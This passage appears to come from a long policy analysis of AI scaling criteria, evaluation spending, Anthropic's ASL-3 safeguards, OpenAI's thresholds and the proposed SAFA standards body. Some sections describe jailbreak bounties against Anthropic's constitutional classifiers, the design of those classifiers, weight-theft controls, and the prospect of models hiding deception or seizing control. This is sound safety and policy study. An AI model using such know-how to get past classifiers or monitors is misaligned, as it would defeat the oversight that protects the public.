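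On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a shorter proposal for thresholds shared across the industry. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making monitorability the condition for passing the first. It also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. It accepts that applying the standards will require judgement, but it names no body to make those judgements and no penalty for a developer that proceeds without meeting the standards.

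Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) described it in mid-September as a self-regulatory body for AI safety standards. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and that their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

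FINRA's authority comes largely from the government. A firm that sells securities to the public in the United States generally has to join FINRA, and a federal regulator oversees its rules. A body without that backing could set a common standard for its members, but it could not force companies to join.

| Proposal | Who sets the criterion | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
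| Amodei's principles | Lawmakers and a government agency | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government can block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | The developer should not go beyond the threshold, but nobody is named to stop it |
| SAFA | The companies' own body | Presumably the same body, as at FINRA | No government power to stop a company that fails or stays out |

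Only Amodei's plan clearly binds a developer that does not want to take part, so it fits the view best. It is also the furthest from taking effect, since Congress would have to pass it. SAFA could start much sooner, and if all the leading companies joined, it might remove much of the disadvantage of testing carefully. But a member that expected to fail an important test could leave.

OpenAI's proposal currently states what standards should achieve. OpenAI did contribute by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe need that kind of information about each other, but a developer that publishes it alone learns nothing about its rivals.

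Amodei's plan leaves open how much discretion the agency would have. He wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports the power to block models because he thinks companies are even less likely to weigh the public's interests correctly. If contested judgements are unavoidable, a law could apply the same criterion to every developer without making it predictable. A developer would know that it had to satisfy the agency but not what would be enough, and it might respond by testing more or by spending the money on lobbying and lawyers instead.

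### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Agreeing on a shared method for testing biological risk is probably fairly safe legally, but agreeing not to release any new model before January is much riskier, because customers would lose the benefit of competition in the meantime. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

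The legal risk can discourage developers from announcing restraint. After OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to withhold its larger models for a while, but said that, because of legal concerns, he was not asking for an announcement or a commitment. If restraint is unannounced, rivals cannot rely on it and staff cannot plan an evaluation around it.

*10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is written for lawyers and assumes that companies can reduce these risks. A standards body could, for example, publish a test and leave each developer to decide independently whether to release a model. But this would weaken the guarantee that rivals will wait. In Han and colleagues' model, one developer may punish another for cheating by slowing it down, but real companies that acted together to do this to a competitor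 would risk a lawsuit.

Legislation avoids most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Mowshowitz makes the same point about settling a lawsuit brought by a state. The antitrust objection is therefore a serious one against a private pact, and it strengthens the case for legislation. It is also a reason to use independent evaluators, who could confirm that a company had met a criterion without passing its technical secrets to competitors.

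### Foreign rivals

An American law would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model. Hot Air argues that this makes pacing impossible. It points out that Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

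How much this matters depends on how long the criterion makes a developer wait. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week evaluation would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and less if the developer could continue other work during the test. Lifland estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. That delay would also fit within the lead if the lead is as long as Amodei thinks. The score on a single index is weak evidence that the lead is shorter.

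The objection about foreign rivals is fairly weak against a duty to evaluate but strong against a criterion that might halt the most advanced work for years. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Developers cannot be sure in advance how long a delay they will face, because a short test may produce a result that requires a long halt.

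Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking international coordination. The US and Chinese governments have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a shared criterion. A domestic law could also set conditions for foreign models sold in the United States, but it would be harder to enforce against models whose weights anyone can download.

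There is still an argument for common rules in the United States despite Chinese competition. If American companies are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei says, each one's closest competitor is probably another American company. A rule that bound both would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, even if it didn't apply to Chinese companies.

### Rules written by incumbents

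Developers that already have large testing teams may favour rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A $10 million evaluation is 2 percent of the value of a $500 million model but half the value of a $20 million one. Han and colleagues also warn that heavy regulation can leave a market to a few big companies.

Much therefore depends on which companies the law covers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hot Air objects that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10^25 operations, when the most advanced models now take about 100 times as many. That threshold is low on its own, but adding the June proposal's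 revenue and spending tests would exempt nearly all start-ups.

Hot Air also suspects that the outside evaluators would be organisations with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Its language is extravagant, but such a conflict of interest is a real possibility in a field where few people have the necessary expertise. A law that let an agency license evaluators could bar those with a financial interest in the companies, as Anthropic already does for reviewers of its Risk Reports, but friendships and shared beliefs would be harder to exclude.

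Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's principles but says the company has supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes that bill as an industry draft from October that would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threaten imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency act much earlier. Bullock says people at Anthropic seem to regard the October bill as a mistake, but he finds that explanation implausible given the company's earlier lobbying.

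A company can sincerely want its rivals to face a criterion and still lobby to keep it easy for itself. If incumbents write the rules, every developer might have to run an evaluation that the largest companies would have run anyway, and total spending would hardly change. Bullock suggests drafting the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

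## The view that conditional criteria are the wrong instrument

Even if the law required every developer to meet a criterion, scaling would usually continue until a test revealed a danger. Some people think governments should not wait for that and should restrain AI development now. Others object that customers, liability and reputation already make developers invest in safety, so fixed criteria mainly add costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

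### Restraint now or later

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, defended such policies against calls for an immediate pause. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask developers to write that condition into their policies. He hoped governments would then turn the policies into law. Before scaling a model that might be able to seize control from people, a developer would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. If it could not, it would have to stop scaling and move its resources to the research needed to gain that understanding, which nobody yet knew how to complete.

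Hubinger expected companies to agree because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and people give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. That advantage disappears once the model exists. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Joe Collman warned that when the stakes were high, companies might reinterpret their policies and press on with regulators' support. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and wanted public scrutiny to prevent it. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise, which largely supports Collman, although the company rewrote the promise openly instead of reinterpreting it.

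Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, objected to where such policies put the burden of proof. Under many scaling policies, people who fear harm need a worrying test result before scaling stops. Aguirre wanted scaling to stop until developers had shown outside organisations that it was safe. He told Hubinger that a company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressures that drive scaling.

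Not every policy works this way. Anthropic's 2025 version put the burden of proof on the company, and Hubinger's plan would require evidence of safety for the most dangerous models. The remaining disagreement is about when developers must provide that evidence and who judges it. Adam Scholl, another participant in the discussion, quoted Amodei as saying in an interview that Anthropic's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". This is an advantage only if the developer can recognise in time when it needs to slow down.

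Hubinger also thought that "pause" was too vague a demand to act on. Greg Colbourn replied that companies could simply stop building bigger models and work out later whether and how to restart. An instruction to stop is clear, as he suggested, but the conditions for ending the pause are much harder to specify. One commenter on Hubinger's post would have waited until scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction, and accepted that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. Another wanted an international halt to progress in chips, then algorithms, then scaling, initially for perhaps 20 years, but thought good scaling policies were probably much better than having a single company pause.

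The case for stopping immediately depends on how dangerous the next model might be. One defender of the six-month pause shared the intuition that the next generation was unlikely to cause extinction, but he did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The absence of such a catastrophe since 2023 is only weak evidence against his estimate, because a catastrophe would have been unlikely even if the risk was 1 percent.

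*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* compares these policies with ISO/IEC 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and argues that developers would have done better to start from existing frameworks. It accepts that much of the work behind the policies is still useful.

### Whether evaluation absorbed too much effort

In February 2026, the argument resumed under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post explaining Anthropic's rewrite. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the focus on conditional commitments a huge waste of resources. He estimated that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into such plans, including the work of evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo. He would have preferred people to tell policymakers directly about the danger and propose measures that would slow development immediately,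 such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips or limits on new data centres. He thought gradual restraint could have begun in 2023, though he had not expected to achieve a sudden pause then.

In his objection, Habryka assumes that criteria did draw resources into evaluation. He thought the evaluations achieved little because companies and governments had not committed to acting on the results.

Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on evaluation predated conditional commitments and had probably attracted more resources throughout, and that evaluations were useful even without a promise to stop. This reply defends evaluation against Habryka's criticism, but it also weakens the case for criteria, because it suggests that much of the testing would have happened without them.

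Beth Barnes, METR's founder, disputed the claim about talent. She thought only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic listed 14 employees who had been part of the AI safety community for years, but Barnes answered that many of them had come from policy, grantmaking or university. Habryka accepted that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. He also lowered his estimate of the scaling policy's effect on Anthropic, from having driven most of its safety efforts to having driven about 15 to 20 percent of the company's work. Nobody in the exchange had systematically counted the people or the money, so the 60 percent figure is only one well-placed observer's guess.

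It is also uncertain whether immediate restraint was politically possible. Karnofsky saw almost no support for it, and thought a global pause in 2023 would have lost valuable safety research while barely reducing the risk compared with a later pause. He noted that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice contained significant elements of the test-and-safeguard approach. Habryka thought the closest thing to a success was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms and did not depend on evaluations. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

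Campaigners can affect what is politically possible. As one critic of Hubinger's post argued in 2023, a moratorium becomes less realistic each time Anthropic or METR describes it as unrealistic. The lack of appetite that Karnofsky observed may partly result from the strategy he helped to promote. But Habryka can't show that a different campaign would have persuaded governments, and Karnofsky had said publicly that he would support a global pause if others shared his views.

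Defenders of conditional commitments had mostly counted on governments to enforce them. In the discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano explained that the tenfold reduction in risk he had talked about assumed international coordination. A reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote in early 2025 that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced through international regulation might be. A comment under Karnofsky's post that appears to be Hubinger's said that such regulation had become extremely unlikely and that people should have less confidence in the original plan. Amodei's November proposal to let the government block dangerous training came after that comment and makes the original plan look somewhat less hopeless, but Congress has not enacted it.

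### How a market can pay for safety

A company that sells access to an AI model may have a commercial reason to make it safer even if nobody holds the company responsible for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers' trust or pays a penalty, while the provider bears no direct loss.

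The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it requires. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's, counting the model's original level of safety as 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much less well the provider's general data suits a firm's task than the firm's own. The cost of accidents depends on b, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. The remaining cost, a, would exist even with perfect training.

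In an invented example with β equal to 1, a firm's accident losses are $1 million divided by the number of units of safety data it has, and each unit costs $100. The firm does best with 100 units, spending $10,000 on data and losing $10,000 to accidents. It adds only 40 units if the provider's training is already worth 60 to it, and none if that training is worth 100 or more.

The provider earns money from its training through the access fee. Its 60 units save each firm $6,000. A provider with half the bargaining power would collect $3,000 of that saving from each firm, or $60,000 from 20 firms. Because the same training serves every client, the provider earns more when it has more clients.

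But the provider would refuse to do the training if it cost $80,000, even though the firms together would save $120,000. With equal bargaining power and ρ equal to 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding their own data. The final products are just as safe in that case, because each firm makes up the shortfall, but 20 firms pay separately for training the provider could have done once. The provider invests more when its profit comes from a subscription rather than a charge per token.

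### What competition changes

A firm with fewer accidents can undercut its rivals, and it ignores the profit they lose as a result. Competition therefore makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces each firm's sales, so each gains less from preventing accidents. The figures below come from applying Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1, assuming that the provider has left some training for the firms to do.

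| Safety data behind each firm's product | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What firms choose | 100 | 80 |
| What would maximise the industry's profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximise market welfare | 107 | 73 |

Tsoy's "market welfare" combines the industry's profits with the benefit customers get from the products. Two firms invest slightly less than the best amount for market welfare, and five invest slightly more, even though each of the five invests less than each of the two. With still more firms, the provider may find it worthwhile to do all the safety training itself, and safety then rises with the number of firms.

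Minimum standards may still be useful despite these results, since Tsoy finds that a standard either increases safety or leaves it unchanged. In the $1 million example, requiring the provider to supply 80 units instead of 60 would save the firms money but leave the final level at 100. A standard of 150 units for the finished products would make them safer, though firms might stop using the model if complying cost too much. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and so does not consider developers that choose easy tests or misread the results.

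Liability has a similar limit. Tsoy finds that if a law merely moved existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety would stay the same and the provider would charge higher fees. New liability increases investment when training can prevent most accidents. If many accidents are unavoidable, the extra cost can reduce profits so much that investment falls.

### Harms that customers will not pay to prevent

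The model covers toxic output, bad advice and other accidents that become less common with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. His main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to customers, though an appendix adds it. Including this harm does not always raise the best amount of safety investment, because safer products sell more and each sale may carry some harm that training cannot prevent.

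The model leaves out people who buy nothing, although they would suffer much of the harm in a catastrophe. A travel agency may pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same chatbot can help make a virus. The market therefore does the least to prevent the harms that scaling and release criteria mainly address.

Everyone in Tsoy's model also knows how safe the AI is, so they would learn nothing from an evaluation. Real clients often can't tell how safe an AI is unless somebody tests it. Large clients could demand such tests themselves, much as they might audit a supplier's data security. They would probably pay to learn about the accidents they expect to be held responsible for.

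### The burden on small developers

The objection about small developers is stronger. A test for a dangerous ability costs about the same no matter how few customers a model has. The earlier example, with a $10 million test and credibility at 90 percent, can be applied to small developers by shrinking the cost of delay and the private gain in proportion to the model's value.

The test, the delay and the risk of failing reduce the developer's expected return by 23 percent for a model worth $500 million and by 71 percent for one worth $20 million. If the model is worth less than about $14.5 million, the developer is better off skipping the test and, in most cases, never releasing the model. Incumbents that write the rules may welcome this effect, but it would occur even if they didn't intend it.

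Hubinger answered that capability-based criteria restrict only models with dangerous abilities, so developers of weaker models could carry on, including those who release their weights. Cheap preliminary tests make this answer more convincing, because a small developer can show that its model is far below the threshold without paying for a large trial. They do not help a small company whose model is close to the threshold. That model may be as dangerous as a large rival's, so exempting the company because of its size would be a mistake. A government could instead pay for the expensive test, which would remove most of the disadvantage without lowering the criterion.

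### What would change the objectors' minds

Aguirre would accept conditional criteria only if an enforceable rule kept scaling paused until outsiders accepted a demonstration of safety. One commenter who defended a pause under Hubinger's post wanted a moratorium until countries had widely accepted common scaling policies, so for him the halt would have to come before any criterion. Colbourn could accept thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet, if developers kept to them. Habryka's objection would be much weaker if a government used evaluation results to slow a leading developer that wanted to continue.

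To be persuaded to support a criterion, someone who relies on the market would need evidence that it had uncovered serious dangers that customers and insurers were not already paying to find, especially dangers to people outside the market. They would also need evidence that small companies with low-risk models passed at little cost and that new companies kept entering the market after the criterion took effect.

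## Whether developers have spent more on evaluation because of their criteria

If a criterion makes a developer evaluate more, the developer should spend more on tests when the criterion takes effect, or give its testers more computing power, staff or time. This increase should be larger than the increase at developers without a criterion, because testing has become more expensive for everybody. Suppose a company's evaluation budget rises from $20 million to $50 million in the year after it adopts a criterion, while a similar company without one raises its budget from $20 million to $40 million. The criterion then explains about $10 million of the first company's $30 million increase.

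No developer seems to publish the spending figures needed for this comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes outside estimates of the total computing power that five leading developers use, which would help put a safety budget in proportion if the budget were known. Companies to compare are also hard to find, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within a few months of it. The companies that care most about safety probably adopt criteria first, and they might have spent more anyway. The remaining evidence is one well-documented case and some scattered numbers, most of which come from the developers themselves.

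### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky explains that the policy of the time required them once the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. The policy required the company to make the model resist jailbreaks by people with fairly modest resources and expertise who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons, and to protect the model's weights from most thieves.

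Anthropic built classifiers to defend against jailbreaks. These are separate AI models that read what a user types and what the main model writes back, and block dangerous content. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

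In tests, the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of real traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a version that used a fortieth of the computing power of the design they had started from and refused 0.05 percent of traffic. These figures cover only the classifiers. Anthropic called the cost of the whole ASL-3 standard to its operations reasonable but gave no amount.

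Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, but he attributes more of the effect to coordination. Engineers had to add the classifiers to the systems that serve customers while keeping those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests that were harmless, decide which customers should get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to keep them working towards it.

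He still calls this only a partial success. The protection covers a narrow set of uses, and he does not count weapons made by novices among the worst dangers of AI. He is also unsure that the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky's verdict on information security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he thinks was good, and to concentrate on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To use invented figures, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to copy one terabyte of weights, and the company would have that long to notice. He considers the controls a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

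Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth controls. If the lower standard was the correct reading, the company may have spent a lot on controls that its criterion did not require.

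Karnofsky advised Anthropic on carrying out this policy before he led the rewrite, so he has reasons both to credit the policy with results and to find fault with the version he replaced. His account contains no budgets or staff numbers, but it is better evidence than a general claim of success because he names particular pieces of work and doubts the value of some of them.

### How much of that work was evaluation

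Most of Anthropic's ASL-3 work was on safeguards, and its policy most clearly called for testing whether skilled attackers could get past them. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack an early version of the classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly every forbidden question.

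This was far more than the minimum of dozens of hours per topic that Anthropic's 2023 policy had expected, which suggests that requiring a result can lead to more testing than requiring a number of hours. But Anthropic paid only for successful attacks, so the hours cost it little. The early version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so participants were not attacking the system that customers later used.

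Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the information in one place exposed the weakest parts of the argument. When staff later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The policy seems to have done less for testing of the model itself. Anthropic could adopt the safeguards without proving that they were needed, so it did not have to find out how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was. It did support a long laboratory trial, which Karnofsky describes as well resourced. But nine months after the safeguards came into force, he was still waiting for the results to be published, so the release did not depend on them. Anthropic had hoped that evidence about its models' abilities would persuade other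 companies and governments to act, and this may have been a stronger reason to support the trial than the criterion was. A criterion that a developer can satisfy by assuming its model is dangerous may lead the developer to shift spending from testing models to testing safeguards.

A developer may also choose a cheap test where the wording of its criteria allows one. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic based its argument about automated research partly on a survey about how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and it had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating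 it completely. An experiment in which researchers did comparable work with and without the model would have been more informative but much more expensive.

### OpenAI's earlier record

In July 2023, five months before it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was for alignment research, and no release depended on it. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported from unnamed sources that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The company had published neither a yearly schedule nor a record of what the team used,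 so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall as it developed.

Testing time at OpenAI seems to have fallen while its framework was in force. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient testing, including automated tests. OpenAI could have done as much testing in less time, since ten people working for a week can do about as much as one person working for ten weeks. But testers complained about the lack of time, and did so again to Axios in 2026, which would be surprising if the framework had been making OpenAI evaluate more thoroughly.

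### The figures from 2026

The clearest figure for computing power comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes how developers could report their allocation. Anthropic examined its own use from 13 to 20 July. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research and development carried out by AI agents.

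These percentages do not show how much Anthropic spends on evaluation. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluation as examples of the safety work included. The percentages also leave out the computing power that serves customers. If research and development used a hypothetical 60 percent of the company's total computing power, safety research would have used 3.6 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says some safety research needs expert labour more than hardware.

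A figure for a single week also can't show whether spending has changed. Suppose research uses 100 units of computing power, of which safety gets 6, and then a big training run ends and the total falls to 60. Safety's share rises to 10 percent without any increase in safety work. The July figure dates from five months after the decision to drop the promise to hold back unsafe models. If that promise had kept safety spending high, spending might have fallen after February, but Anthropic has not released a comparable figure from before the decision.

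Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public provides little more information. Wang and Soni, Reuters reporters who reviewed a draft in September, found that Anthropic described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear, but did not disclose what it spent on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. Anthropic filed a public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Six percent of that would be about $540 million, but the computing bill for safety research was probably well below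 this because much of the $8.95 billion paid for serving customers. Evaluation accounted for only part of the safety research bill.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional people to safety projects. That is about 2 percent of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing. This is the kind of response a criterion ought to produce, because Anthropic had just declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, and its policy calls for more systematic testing and better records at that point. But the policy does not specify a number of staff, and Anthropic has not said how many of these people will evaluate models.

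| Resource | Reported by | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 hours of attacks on early classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | Evaluation of safeguards |
| 23.7 percent more computing power to run a model with classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | Safeguards |
| About 6 percent of research computing power in one week of July 2026 | Anthropic | Alignment, interpretability and evaluation together |
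| 20 percent more computing power for monitored work from August 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards |
| More than 100 additional staff in autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Safety projects of unstated kinds |
| Six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months | Mowshowitz | Evaluation by outsiders |

Only Apollo's work and the attacks on the classifiers are clearly evaluation. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo followed a public pledge to give evaluators access, and no model's release is known to depend on the arrangement.

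### What else could explain the spending

Laws may explain recent spending instead. California, New York and the EU have all adopted rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that tests more in 2026 may be doing it to comply. Laws are less likely to explain the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025, because neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor California's law had taken effect by then. The criteria may also have indirectly influenced the laws, since Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary policies helped inform them.

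Incidents can raise safety spending faster than policies do. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes Altman's description of the July attack on Hugging Face as "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". OpenAI tightened its monitoring and research security in the following weeks. In August it also concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, which brought its own requirements. Because the attack and this conclusion came within a month of each other, outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra spending each caused.

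Employees were pressing for caution at the same time. More than a thousand staff of frontier companies, including senior executives, signed a statement to warn that development could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask for larger evaluation budgets, but a company that fears losing researchers may fund safety work even without fixed criteria.

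Customers are a less convincing explanation. Anthropic tells investors in its draft prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but it also calls the returns on safety uncertain and says that new models drive its revenue. The prospectus is written for investors, though, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplays in it how much it is willing to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. Posts written for the public may overstate it.

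The best evidence that Anthropic's policy itself affected its ASL-3 work is which risks the company focused on. General concern about safety, or pressure from staff, would probably have led to broad improvements. Instead, Anthropic concentrated on the dangers covered by its policy, chemical and biological misuse and the theft of weights, and Karnofsky suspects that it neglected more ordinary security as a result. Customer demand probably doesn't explain the work either, since customers had little reason to ask for limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, and many disliked having harmless requests blocked. The policy very probably moved resources in this case, though mostly towards safeguards and testing them.

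### A disclosure that would settle the matter

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a regular disclosure to verify that companies have slowed their work on capabilities. Much of the design could also be used to track spending on evaluation. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, who or what started the job, and the code or data involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

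The categories would need to change. Dean and Larsen separate the classifiers that check for misuse from research, but they group evaluations with internal coding agents and parts of training. They also count any job that helps both capabilities and safety as capability work. This might include some elicitation, because a better way to draw out a model's abilities can also improve the product. The total for evaluation would then be too low.

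Ensuring that the figures are accurate is harder. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be enough to detect a big shift away from capability research. But if the error applies to all of a company's computing power, it could easily exceed the entire evaluation budget. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where misreporting has consequences, first in the framework that California's law requires and later in financial disclosures or under stricter regulation.

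The disclosure would also have to include more than computing power, such as the hours that staff spend on evaluation, payments to outside testers and trial participants, and the number of days testers have with each model before the company decides what to do with it. Companies may object that these details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave that reason when it redacted much of METR's study of its research pace, and ETV Bharat reports that the company also did not want to show others how to go faster. A total for biological testing would probably raise less concern about either problem.

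The most useful records would go back several years and list spending separately for each danger. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for chemical and biological weapons but promised only to investigate the risk of cyber attack. Staff pressure and growing revenue would have affected both kinds of testing. If spending on biological tests rose sharply as models neared the threshold, while spending on cyber tests rose only gradually, the threshold would be a likely cause. But Anthropic might have set it for the danger it already intended to test most. Records from after February 2026, when the promise ended, would help settle this, because a company that had always intended to do this testing would have had no reason to cut it then.

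## Whether criteria hold when keeping them is expensive

Anthropic considered the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable, but a criterion is harder to keep when doing so would delay a valuable model or training run. A developer that expects to abandon its criterion in that situation has less reason to pay for the evaluation. Developers have faced this choice several times since 2025. They have also delayed models and training when no published criterion required it, so a delay alone is not evidence that a criterion worked.

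### Promises that gave way

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include the abilities that would place a model at ASL-4 and tests to warn that a model was getting close. Outsiders would then have known where the next stopping point was before the company reached the current one.

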